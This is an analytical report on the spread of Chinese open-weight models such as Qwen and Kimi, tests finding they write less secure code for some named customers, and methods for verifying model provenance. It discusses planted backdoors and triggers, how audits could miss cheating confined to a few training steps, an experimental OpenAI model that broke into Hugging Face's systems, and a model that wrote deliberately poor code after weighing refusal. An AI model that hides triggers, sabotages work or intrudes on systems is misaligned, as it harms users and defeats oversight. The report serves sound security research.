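Hugging Face (2026) wrote in its spring report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year, more than any other country's. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as the year ending in February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. These can't be shares of all downloads, because Hugging Face also attributed 39% of downloads in 2025 to independent or unaffiliated developers, and the three figures add up to more than 116%. Hugging Face may have left out models with no clear home country, or assigned them to countries in a way the report's text doesn't explain.

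Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because the Hub counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests. A company that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one to the count. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), very small models, with under 1 billion weights, make up 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion make up 1%. One small model, which turns sentences into numbers for search engines, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. That is about three-quarters of the 2.045 billion downloads that CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports for the whole Qwen family on the Hub in 2026.

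*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models and counts their derivatives, which are models that other people have made from them and uploaded to the Hub. It excludes derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that someone has only converted to run on a personal computer. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for almost all of the February share, at 69% of new derivatives.

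February's figure may have been unusually high, because Alibaba released a new generation of Qwen that month. Lambert and Brand say Qwen's share was 40% or more and growing slowly between May 2025 and March 2026. The count also depends on labels that identify each derivative's base model. It misses fine-tuned models that companies keep private, which probably include most of those in commercial products. Lambert and Brand campaign for more American open models, so they have some interest in showing a Chinese lead, but they have published their method and the list of models they track.

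They also use data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. OpenRouter records how much text each model processes, which is closer to actual use, but only for its own customers.

| What it counts | Chinese share | What it mainly misses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub downloads, year to February 2026 | 41% | How much anyone uses a model after downloading it | Hugging Face |
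| Downloads of the main language models, November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | The same | Lambert and Brand |
| New public derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | Private fine-tuning | Lambert and Brand |
| Text processed by leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 73% | Use outside OpenRouter | Lambert and Brand |

China ranks first on all four measures, but they don't identify a single default model. Lambert and Brand also divided models into seven size classes and listed the most downloaded model in each as of May 2026. American models led four classes, with Meta's Llama first in two and OpenAI's gpt-oss first in the other two. Qwen led the two smallest classes, and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, led the largest.

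The leading supplier of base models has also changed quickly. The French company Mistral supplied the base for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023. Meta peaked at 44% in August 2024, and Qwen then overtook it. But old models can stay in use long after developers stop building new projects on them. Of the 25 most downloaded models on the Hub, 13 date from 2022.

### How a checkpoint becomes a default

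Qwen became a default without being chosen by a standards body. Performance rankings gave Chinese models an early advantage. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the best Chinese open model passed the best American one in December 2024. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in July 2025. Lambert and Brand argue that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who can download any model for free tend to pick the best.

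Rankings don't fully explain which models become defaults, though. In Hugging Face's August data, only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked by users. No model released in 2026 had reached the top 25 for downloads, although several had attracted a lot of attention.

Price matters too, especially for companies that process a lot of text. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's latest figures, compares GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 did better in a web page design test and cost $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Fable 5. In some benchmark tests, leading open models reached similar scores two to five months after the best closed ones.

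Hugging Face attributes Qwen's popularity with developers to steady releases, a wide range of sizes and the Apache 2.0 licence. The licence lets companies change a model and sell the result without asking Alibaba. The range of sizes lets a developer try an idea on a laptop with a small Qwen model and then move to a larger one.

Other people's tools then make it easier for more developers to choose the same model. According to the August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, one of the largest sources of derivatives on the Hub is Unsloth, a group that publishes copies of models ready for fine-tuning, and many of its copies are of Qwen. Developers have also converted Qwen models 28,531 times into a popular format for running them on personal computers, and Alibaba made only 54 of those conversions. Tutorials probably have a similar effect, since a reader who copies the example code also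 copies the name of the model in it.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements and then to more adoption. By August 2026, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives on the Hub, and 凤凰网 puts the number at over 170,000 by the end of November. Alibaba claims more than 300,000. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen label.

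RSA set BSAFE's default for all its customers, and one large contract could influence that choice. Many separate decisions made Qwen popular, so a government would find it harder to secretly buy the same result. But nobody who made those decisions was responsible for checking the checkpoint for everyone else, and most of them had no access to its training data.

### From Kimi to Cursor

The American company Anysphere makes the programming tool Cursor and its code-writing model, Composer 2. An outside developer discovered that Anysphere had built Composer 2 on Kimi, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Anysphere disclosed this only later, according to Particle News. Programmers who use Composer 2 in Cursor are therefore writing software with a model fine-tuned from Moonshot's checkpoint.

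Moonshot knows the most about Kimi because it chose the training data and ran the training, but even Moonshot may not know everything. *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes Moonshot as one of several companies accused of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If the accusation is true, some of Kimi's behaviour came from American models whose training Moonshot could not see.

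Anysphere knew which checkpoint it had started from and what it had added. It could read every weight in Kimi and run scanners on them, but could not work out from them exactly what Moonshot had trained on. Before the disclosure, a programmer using Composer 2 saw only the Cursor name. Afterwards, they could look up Kimi, but could learn no more about its training than Anysphere could. People who use software written with Composer 2 probably don't know that either model was involved, much as the owner of a Canon printer would not have known that it contained BSAFE.

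Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Airbnb has since said that American models handle the great majority of its AI work and that any Chinese ones are open versions run by approved American providers, according to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026). Using an American provider should keep customers' messages away from Alibaba, but it would not remove a trigger hidden in Qwen's weights.

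Some products let the customer choose the base model. Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the American AI company Thinking Machines, offers only open-weight models. Developers who use Tinker can know which base model they picked, but the people who use their products may not.

The nationality of the company that releases a model doesn't reliably show where its weights came from. American organisations released many open models with more than 100 billion weights in the first seven months of 2026. Most were fine-tuned, compressed or converted versions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's August report.

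### The argument in Washington

On 29 April 2026, two Republican-led House committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere about their use of Chinese models. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that the committees asked which models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what contact they had had with the suppliers. According to Particle News, the committees also asked whether anyone had checked the weights before deployment, which is similar to a question RSA's customers could usefully have asked about Dual EC.

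The committees' announcement combines several concerns. John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, said Chinese AI companies could hand customers' data to their government. That worry is reasonable when a company sends data to a supplier's servers, but much less so when it runs the model on its own. The announcement also cites federal tests in which Chinese models repeated official narratives far more often than American ones. Moolenaar added that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities", but the announcement gives no example.

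The committees took a more careful position in their 31 July letter to the delivery company DoorDash. In *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the chairmen accept that companies may choose these models for their ability, lower cost and flexibility, and to avoid depending on a few closed suppliers. They call for better American open-weight models and for safeguards in sensitive uses.

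The Trump administration considered going further. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) cites a July Axios report that officials were discussing cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing. In 2025, the Commerce Department had also looked at adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required a licence for American access to their technology. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that it had not done so as of 15 October.

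In November, Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a milder measure, which would require American companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) says the aim was to discourage use without a ban, and that it was unclear whether the plan had much support. Moolenaar called disclosure an important step, while the Chinese embassy objected to the politicisation of trade and technology.

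Supporters of open models argue that restrictions would have drawbacks of their own. In Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica doubts that limits on American developers would stop malicious users elsewhere from getting similar models. He also questions leaving the most powerful systems to a few companies. Hall gives an example from the summer of 2026, when an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face used a Chinese open model instead.

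Open weights also make a model easier to check. Most of the scanners researchers have built need the weights, which closed suppliers don't provide. A company that downloads a checkpoint can keep using the exact version it tested, whereas a closed supplier can change its model at any time. If a ban on Chinese models pushed companies towards closed American ones, outsiders could examine less of what those companies use. But anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, and the supplier can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

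Lack of access to training data is a problem with models from outside China too. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Ai2 (2026), an American research institute, does release its training data along with its weights, and Mozilla reports that a Swiss public consortium also released its data and training code. But publishing training data hasn't made a model the default. Lambert and Brand count 14.8 million downloads for Ai2's models between August 2025 and March 2026, when Qwen's total stood at 942 million.

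A rule covering only Chinese suppliers would not have applied to Dual EC, because the NSA, NIST and RSA are all American. A disclosure rule would be more useful if it covered base models from every country. It would also have to say how far back a company must trace a model's origins, or a business that bought a coding tool like Cursor could truthfully report that its supplier was American. Even then, someone would have to act on the information. RSA listed Dual EC as the default in its public documentation, but cryptographers didn't notice for years.

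## Has a widely used open model been shown to treat some users worse on purpose?

No, but three companies have reported that Chinese open models write less secure code when the prompt names certain customers. Their tests are the best public evidence for the "hidden vulnerabilities" that John Moolenaar warned about. None of the tests shows that anyone introduced the weakness deliberately, and all three companies concede this in their reports.

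### Three tests of who the code is for

Each company gave models the same programming tasks many times and varied the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to a model. In these prompts, the company specified who the code was for.

The first test came from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how its researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 directly, so that no filter on DeepSeek's servers could affect the results. They combined 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt and ran each combination five times, which gave 250 responses per version. The share of responses with vulnerable code was 19% when the prompt named no customer and 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

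Another language model graded the code. When a person graded 85 of the responses by the same scheme, the model's verdicts were 91% accurate. Errors at that rate would tend to make a difference between customers look smaller rather than create one, unless the model graded code for some customers more harshly.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In some cases it planned the whole program in its reasoning and then declined to write it. CrowdStrike found the same biases, often stronger, in a smaller model that started as Meta's Llama and was then trained on R1's answers. So a model can have this kind of bias even if it was originally American.

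In May 2026, Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, tested four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), gives the number of trials as more than 2,800, while the technical appendix gives 3,389. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of these for vulnerabilities. When the code was for a US federal agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's stayed the same, and Claude's fell by 18%.

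If Booz Allen spread the scored trials evenly, each model had about 200, divided among 27 versions of the system prompt and several tasks. Neither the report nor the appendix gives a margin of error, but a Booz Allen press release says three of the Chinese models produced "significantly more vulnerable code". That is hard to accept for all three, because if Claude's fall of 18% could be chance, so could rises of 5% and 20%. If Claude's fall is real, then naming the customer changes an American model's code too.

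Hirundo, a company that retrains AI models to remove unwanted behaviour, ran the narrowest test and measured its results best. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes how Hirundo had a fairly small version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, where users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Hirundo generated 190 apps each for a US defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group. Another 380 were for neutral customers, either nobody in particular or a local football fan club. Hirundo then ran the apps and attacked them with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked, which is more reliable than having an AI grade the code.

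All three companies sell products or services that these results make more attractive. CrowdStrike sells security software. Booz Allen tells the government that the company already has the expertise and tools to test foreign models. Hirundo evaluates and repairs open models for the organisations that run them. This doesn't make their results wrong, but it gives the companies a reason to lead with their largest numbers.

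### A 19% increase or an 11-point gap

Luria's first headline result is that apps for the US defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than apps for the Chinese one. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, gives the rates as 70% and 59%. That is a difference of 11 percentage points, or a relative increase of 19% (70 ÷ 59 ≈ 1.19).

Uren points out that even the customer who got the better code received an app that failed more than half the time. That matters more to a buyer than the relative figure, which sounds more dramatic but leaves this out. This model's code needs checking before use, whoever it is for.

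The 11-point gap is also quite uncertain. With 190 apps in each group, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.70 × 0.30/190 + 0.59 × 0.41/190) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

The 95% interval, about two standard errors on either side of the measured gap, is roughly 1 to 21 points, so the true gap could be trivial or nearly twice what Hirundo measured. If the customer made no difference, a gap at least as large as the measured one would still turn up about 2.5% of the time. These figures assume that all 190 apps in each group ran. If some didn't, the interval would be wider.

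The same calculation works for two other published results:

| Comparison | Vulnerable or hackable | Gap in points (95% interval) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: Tibetan control system v. no customer | 27.2% v. 19% | 8 (1 to 16) | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder: US v. Chinese defence contractor | 70% v. 59% | 11 (1 to 21) | 19% |
| Qwen3-Coder, told to write secure code: US defence contractor v. neutral | 74% v. 59% | 15 (2 to 28) | 27% |

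The 27% is Hirundo's own figure. Because of rounding, it differs slightly from the 25% increase calculated from 59 and 74. All three intervals barely exclude zero. Booz Allen's 130% can't go in the table because it is a change in a score, not in the share of programs with a flaw.

### What many comparisons do to a result

A result with a 2.5% probability of arising by chance is fairly convincing if the researchers planned that one comparison in advance, but much less so if they made many comparisons and reported the most striking one.

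CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions of the system prompt with the one that named no customer. At the usual 5% threshold, about six of those comparisons would look significant even if the customer never mattered. So the 27.2% figure for Tibet is weak evidence on its own. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code. This pattern is better evidence, because false positives would not tend to fall on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. But CrowdStrike doesn't give separate rates for these groups, or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

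*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-OSS-120B, an American open model, wrote code for users with different personal descriptions. An automated scanner flagged 48 security issues for the neutral user and between 34 and 71 for the others. The differences followed no systematic pattern, but someone who reported only the highest number could have claimed a 48% increase over the neutral user.

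According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), Hirundo tried 11 tasks in a small trial, chose the one with the clearest gap, and deliberately picked the US and Hong Kong customers as extreme cases. Even if there were no real effect, there would be a 43% chance that at least one of the 11 tasks showed a statistically significant gap. If Hirundo built all new apps after choosing the task, a chance gap in the trial could not have affected the final result. But the result would still apply to only one task and one model, and the gap on a typical task is probably smaller.

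The two Qwen3-Coder gaps in the table come from separate batches of apps and are in the same direction, as is Booz Allen's result for the same model. A real difference is therefore more likely than not, though its size is unclear.

### Sabotage, political training or association

If Hirundo's 11-point gap is real, someone may have planted it. Triggers that researchers have trained into models in the laboratory often work more than 90% of the time, so the gap is small by comparison. That doesn't rule out sabotage, because a careful saboteur might accept a weak effect that is easier to deny.

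The flaws fit sabotage less well. They include missing login checks and passwords written into the code, which any competent attacker could exploit. Such flaws would make a poor backdoor by the measure Schneier and colleagues call control, because China's rivals could use them as easily as China could. It would also be odd for someone working for the Chinese state to leave a Chinese defence contractor with apps that attackers could break into 59% of the time.

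CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 specifically to write insecure code, and suggests that the flaws are a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require public AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". A model trained to treat Falun Gong or the Uyghurs negatively might respond badly whenever they come up, even in a programming task. In a similar effect, called emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere.

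If this is the cause, the code should be worst on subjects that the model also censors. CrowdStrike's results broadly fit this, as does a case in Booz Allen's appendix in which MiniMax M2.5 was asked to write air defence software. In its reasoning, the model cited a rule against helping with any military system and considered whether to refuse, then wrote unusually buggy code. The system prompt hadn't named a customer, so the model seems to have done worse work because the task conflicted with its own rules, not because of who was asking.

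Political training explains other results less well. Kimi K2.5 also refused politically sensitive tasks, but its code got no worse for a US federal agency. And a US federal agency isn't a forbidden subject in China, so political training could explain Qwen3-Coder's result only if it affected the model beyond forbidden subjects.

Booz Allen tried to separate politics from general caution by writing pairs of requests that were identical except that one was about China and the other about Russia. It reports in an appendix that every Chinese model refused the China version and accepted the Russia version "in all cases". That claim is too strong, because Booz Allen's own chart shows that no model refused more than 80% of the China-related tasks on average. The models may well refuse tasks aimed at China more often, though.

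A model could also learn the difference from its pretraining data, without any political training. Much of the text that mentions Tibet or the Islamic State concerns conflict, and the model may have learned to associate such names with worse or more suspicious material. In that case, models from other countries should show similar gaps, and the gaps should also appear for groups that China has no particular quarrel with. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), a summary of early reports on CrowdStrike's research, lists the Islamic State among the groups for which DeepSeek wrote more flawed code. Most governments oppose the Islamic State, so hostility to Beijing's critics can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary safety training, which teaches models not to help terrorists, might also have contributed.

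In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) report some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. They tested whether mentioning an industry, such as defence, banking or nuclear power, affected the security of a model's code. They ran 5,355 trials on models that included Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and found no reliable effect for any of eight industries. Their prompts didn't mention nationalities or political groups, so this isn't a failed replication of the three company tests. Their automated scanners also missed many flaws. But the results suggest that the word "defence" alone doesn't generally make code less secure.

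### Hirundo's removal test

Unlike the other two companies, Hirundo tried to remove the cause. It retrained Qwen3-Coder to drop its pro-government political behaviour, then built the apps again with the retrained model. On Hirundo's own set of 500 political questions, 46.6% of the original model's answers counted as censored, biased or propagandistic, compared with 4.0% of the retrained model's. In the rebuilt apps, the three gaps in code security were no longer statistically significant.

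Luria says the removal test proves that the weakness is in the model's weights, but that was already fairly clear because Hirundo had run the model itself and changed only the customer's name. The test also suggests a possible link between the political behaviour and the code. Schneier (2026), in *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, asked for more detail on how Hirundo removed the bias. Luria replied in the comments that Hirundo had not unlearned any coding tasks and had concentrated on geopolitical bias. If so, the result supports the side-effect explanation.

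But a gap that is no longer statistically significant may still exist. With 190 apps per customer, a test would miss a remaining gap of 5 points about five times out of six. Detecting a gap that small four times out of five would take about 1,500 apps per customer. Retraining another copy of the model to forget something unrelated would also help. If the gaps disappeared from that copy too, the political training might have had nothing to do with them.

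One significant gap remained in the modified model, between the US defence contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo thinks the model may now be reacting to the type of organisation instead of the country. An association in the data would explain this better than political training would. This possibility also suggests that the comparison between the two defence contractors is the most informative of Hirundo's three, since only the country differs. The Hong Kong comparison changes both the politics and the type of organisation, because the neutral customers did not include a democracy group from elsewhere.

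None of this can establish intent. Undoing the political training should remove an accidental side effect of it, but should also remove a planted trigger that depended on the model's idea of who Beijing's opponents are. Hirundo acknowledges in its appendix that it cannot tell from the study whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. Luria nonetheless calls the earlier findings "early evidence of backdoors", although Booz Allen had written that it didn't see models inserting backdoors into code.

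A reader of Schneier's post pointed out that someone who wanted to spread a doctored model could warn people about bias in Qwen and offer a "clean" version. There is no sign that Hirundo has done this, but a company that switches to its modified model has to trust Hirundo as well as Alibaba.

### Replications, replies and government tests

*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no independent replication of Hirundo's results, and no reply from Qwen's developers, as of 1 November 2026. The closest thing to a replication is that Booz Allen and Hirundo both found that Qwen3-Coder wrote worse code for American customers. But they measured it differently, Hirundo borrowed one of its neutral customers from Booz Allen, and both had a commercial interest in the answer.

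The evidence for political censorship is more independent. The same article describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* in which researchers asked models from China and elsewhere 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. This makes it more plausible that political training could have side effects, but the study didn't test code.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has also evaluated Chinese open models, and NIST lists its assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Digital Watch reported the main finding about DeepSeek's model under the headline *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation with the British government's AI Security Institute, assessed the cybersecurity skills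 of Moonshot's model. A model's hacking skill gives little evidence about whether it writes weaker code for some customers, so these findings neither support nor contradict the three companies.

In November 2026 the House committees investigating American companies' use of Chinese models published their report. One finding listed by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This finding fairly describes what the companies reported, and it isn't a claim that anyone planned the differences. The report also has a classified annex, so the committees may have evidence that the public can't assess.

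### From behaviour to intent

Suspicion of Dual EC came from mathematics, so nobody needed to run thousands of trials or argue about statistical significance. Support for the idea that it was weakened on purpose came from people and documents, such as Johnson's email and the memos Snowden leaked, but the experts who reviewed NIST's files still disagreed.

The case against the Chinese models is weaker on both counts. The tests show differences in average behaviour, which could have several causes, but they don't show a hidden mechanism that only one party could use. No one has published an internal memo, a former employee's account or training examples showing that a developer wanted the model to write insecure code for particular customers.

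A model's behaviour could provide stronger evidence of intent than it has so far. A word like "Tibet" might affect a model in many innocent ways, but there is no obvious reason why a meaningless string of characters would make it leave out login checks. If a string did so reliably, it would be hard to believe this was an accident. It would also suggest intent if a model repeatedly wrote flaws that only someone with a secret number could exploit, as with Dual EC. None of the three companies has reported either behaviour.

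Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, but still recommends banning the models from US government and critical infrastructure work. These positions are compatible because a buyer who gets worse code has a good reason to avoid a model, whether or not anyone intended the flaws. But that argument depends on measured performance and applies equally to a model from any country. A ban based on where a model comes from needs a separate argument, such as the Chinese government's power over Chinese developers.

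## What would let a user check a model instead of trusting its supplier?

No existing method lets someone who downloads a large model confirm that nobody planted a backdoor in it. They can check some narrower things, such as who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since.

### Signatures and provenance records

To sign a model, a supplier computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes, and signs the list with a private key. A user recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered even one weight since signing, the hashes won't match. Signing and checking take almost no compute compared with training.

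CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an AI security industry group, suggests that suppliers sign not only a model's files but also statements about how they made the model and how it scored on particular tests. A user can recompute hashes and rerun a public test, but still has to take the supplier's word for how the model was trained. The signature only makes it harder for the supplier to deny later that it gave that account.

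CoSAI advises suppliers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could change the weights between training and publication. For more than three years, Juniper shipped official releases containing a constant that an intruder had inserted, and a signature added at release would have been valid for each one.

Suppliers have begun to sign their models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free signing tool, released in April 2025 by a working group with members from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the tool, describes a prototype for Google's model site Kaggle that signs models automatically when their makers upload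 them.

A signature helps only if someone checks it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a public security database had flagged, mostly for dangers such as files that can run hidden code when a program loads them. They found references to these models in more than 5,000 open-source projects. None of the recurring patterns in the projects' code included a check of where the model came from. The sample probably makes developers in general look more careless than they are, since those who check would tend to avoid flagged models.

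Records of what a model was built from are also often incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, 29.6% had a listed base model and 7.1% had at least one listed training dataset.

Many people never run the file that the supplier signed. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, so people who run models on their own computers often download a copy that a third party has compressed to about 4 bits per weight. The third party can sign its copy, but the signature shows only who made the copy, not whether it was made from the original without other changes.

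An outsider could check a compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, looked at 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, partly because the file format has no field for the software settings. Even for four collections that documented their inputs well, they could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. After supplying a missing compiler setting and, for some models, a more detailed recipe, they rebuilt seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors.

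A compiler setting determines whether a computer rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Under one setting, every machine tested produced the same file, with almost no loss of quality. But that setting isn't the default in llama.cpp, the software that makes these files.

Users with enough memory can compress the signed weights themselves. That protects them from a dishonest third party, but not from a supplier who prepares the original weights so that the model misbehaves only after compression.

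### Randomness that the trainer did not choose

A correctly signed model could still contain a backdoor introduced through the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some simple networks no efficient test can find such a backdoor. As a remedy, they discuss verifying the training itself, including the source of its random numbers, and they list three ways to handle that source.

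The client can supply the random numbers used in training. This would suit the bank in the loan example. It works less well for a public checkpoint with thousands of users, because everyone else would have to trust that the client and the trainer had not colluded.

Alternatively, the trainer can prove that it drew the random numbers properly. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a system that does this for training that adds random noise to protect the privacy of people in the data. The system keeps the random numbers and the model's weights in a protected part of the processor, which the computer's owner cannot alter. An ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations, and the protected part recomputes a random sample of them. Users then have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Recent NVIDIA GPUs offer similar protection, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell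 GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at the start. The signed measurement can show which training program ran, but not whether its data was clean.

The third option is for several parties to generate the numbers together. Suppose a university, a regulator and a rival company each pick a secret string of bits. Each publishes a hash of its string, which commits it to that choice. Then all three reveal their strings and combine them with XOR. If the strings are 1011, 0110 and 0100, the result is 1001. As long as one party picks at random and keeps its string secret until the others have committed, nobody can steer the result. A party that dislikes the outcome could refuse to reveal its string, so the rules must specify in advance what happens then. The trainer should also publish its recipe before the draw and report any run it abandons. Otherwise,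 it could repeat the draw until it got a model it liked.

A simpler measure is to derive every random number from one published seed with a public generator. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, did this for a small language model, using the seed 42. Each random number depends only on the seed and on its position in the sequence, so anyone can recompute it on different hardware. A saboteur would have to find a seed that happened to produce specially prepared values, and finding one is very unlikely for the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. As with a hashed seed for Dual EC's Q, the model might still have a weakness, but its trainer would have no easy way to find it.

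These measures all work only if someone can also check the rest of the training, since a dishonest trainer could accept good random numbers and then ignore them. More seriously, Goldwasser and colleagues note that their options suit a client who rents computing power and specifies everything else, whereas the supplier of an open model also chooses the design and the data.

Testing the generator takes less work but establishes less. Dahiya and colleagues, who used an altered generator to inflate safety certificates, want one set of tests for certifying a system and another for catching attacks while it runs. They recommend several tests for each distribution, because every bell-curve test they tried missed some of their alterations. They also want outsiders to examine a generator's design and code. Cryptographic programs often pass the computer's random numbers through their own generator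 for protection, but this takes several thousand instructions per number, which is too slow for many AI programs. No practical set of tests would catch the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

### Open data and runs that others can repeat

Suppliers of open-weight models usually publish little about their training. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) scored 41 releases on 24 kinds of information about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases averaged 5.19, and none came with its training code or enough information to reconstruct its data. Newer models were not reliably better documented. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11 and rose in six.

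The other 14 releases were fully open, meaning their developers published the data and code as well as the weights. They averaged 16.07, but they were bound to score higher because the information being scored also helped define the group.

Fully open models now reach a useful size. The Swiss project behind Apertus has released models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, along with their data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. According to *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the first versions trained on 15 trillion tokens and the new ones on up to 4 trillion more. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion weights and checkpoints from every major stage of training. Ai2 (2025) released similar material for Olmo 3, which has up to 32 billion weights. Some larger models are partly open. Interconnects AI reports that most of the data for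 NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights, is public.

Open training data lets outsiders search for planted documents. It doesn't show that the published weights came from that data alone. Outsiders could train the model again and compare the weights, but this is very expensive and normally gives slightly different weights even if everyone is honest.

An auditor who retrains a model on different chips can get slightly different weights because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum into thousands of pieces, and different chips combine the pieces in different orders. Training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, so the small differences build up. The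 auditor can't easily tell whether rounding or a few hundred undisclosed training documents changed the weights.

Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, removed this obstacle by forcing every kind of chip to add in the same order and round in the same way. They trained their model, OPEN-1B, which has 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code and a hash of the model's state after each of its 80,957 training steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check whether the result matches the published hash exactly.

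Replaying the whole run on one such computer isn't feasible, so they propose that many volunteers each check some of the steps. Random checks work well only if the cheating is spread out. If a trainer cheated in 250 steps and auditors replayed a random 1% of the run, the auditors would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰) of catching at least one bad step. If the trainer cheated in only one step, the chance would be 1%. For most of the run, each step covered 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so 250 short documents could all fit in one step. Volunteers would have to check nearly every step to rule out cheating confined to a single step.

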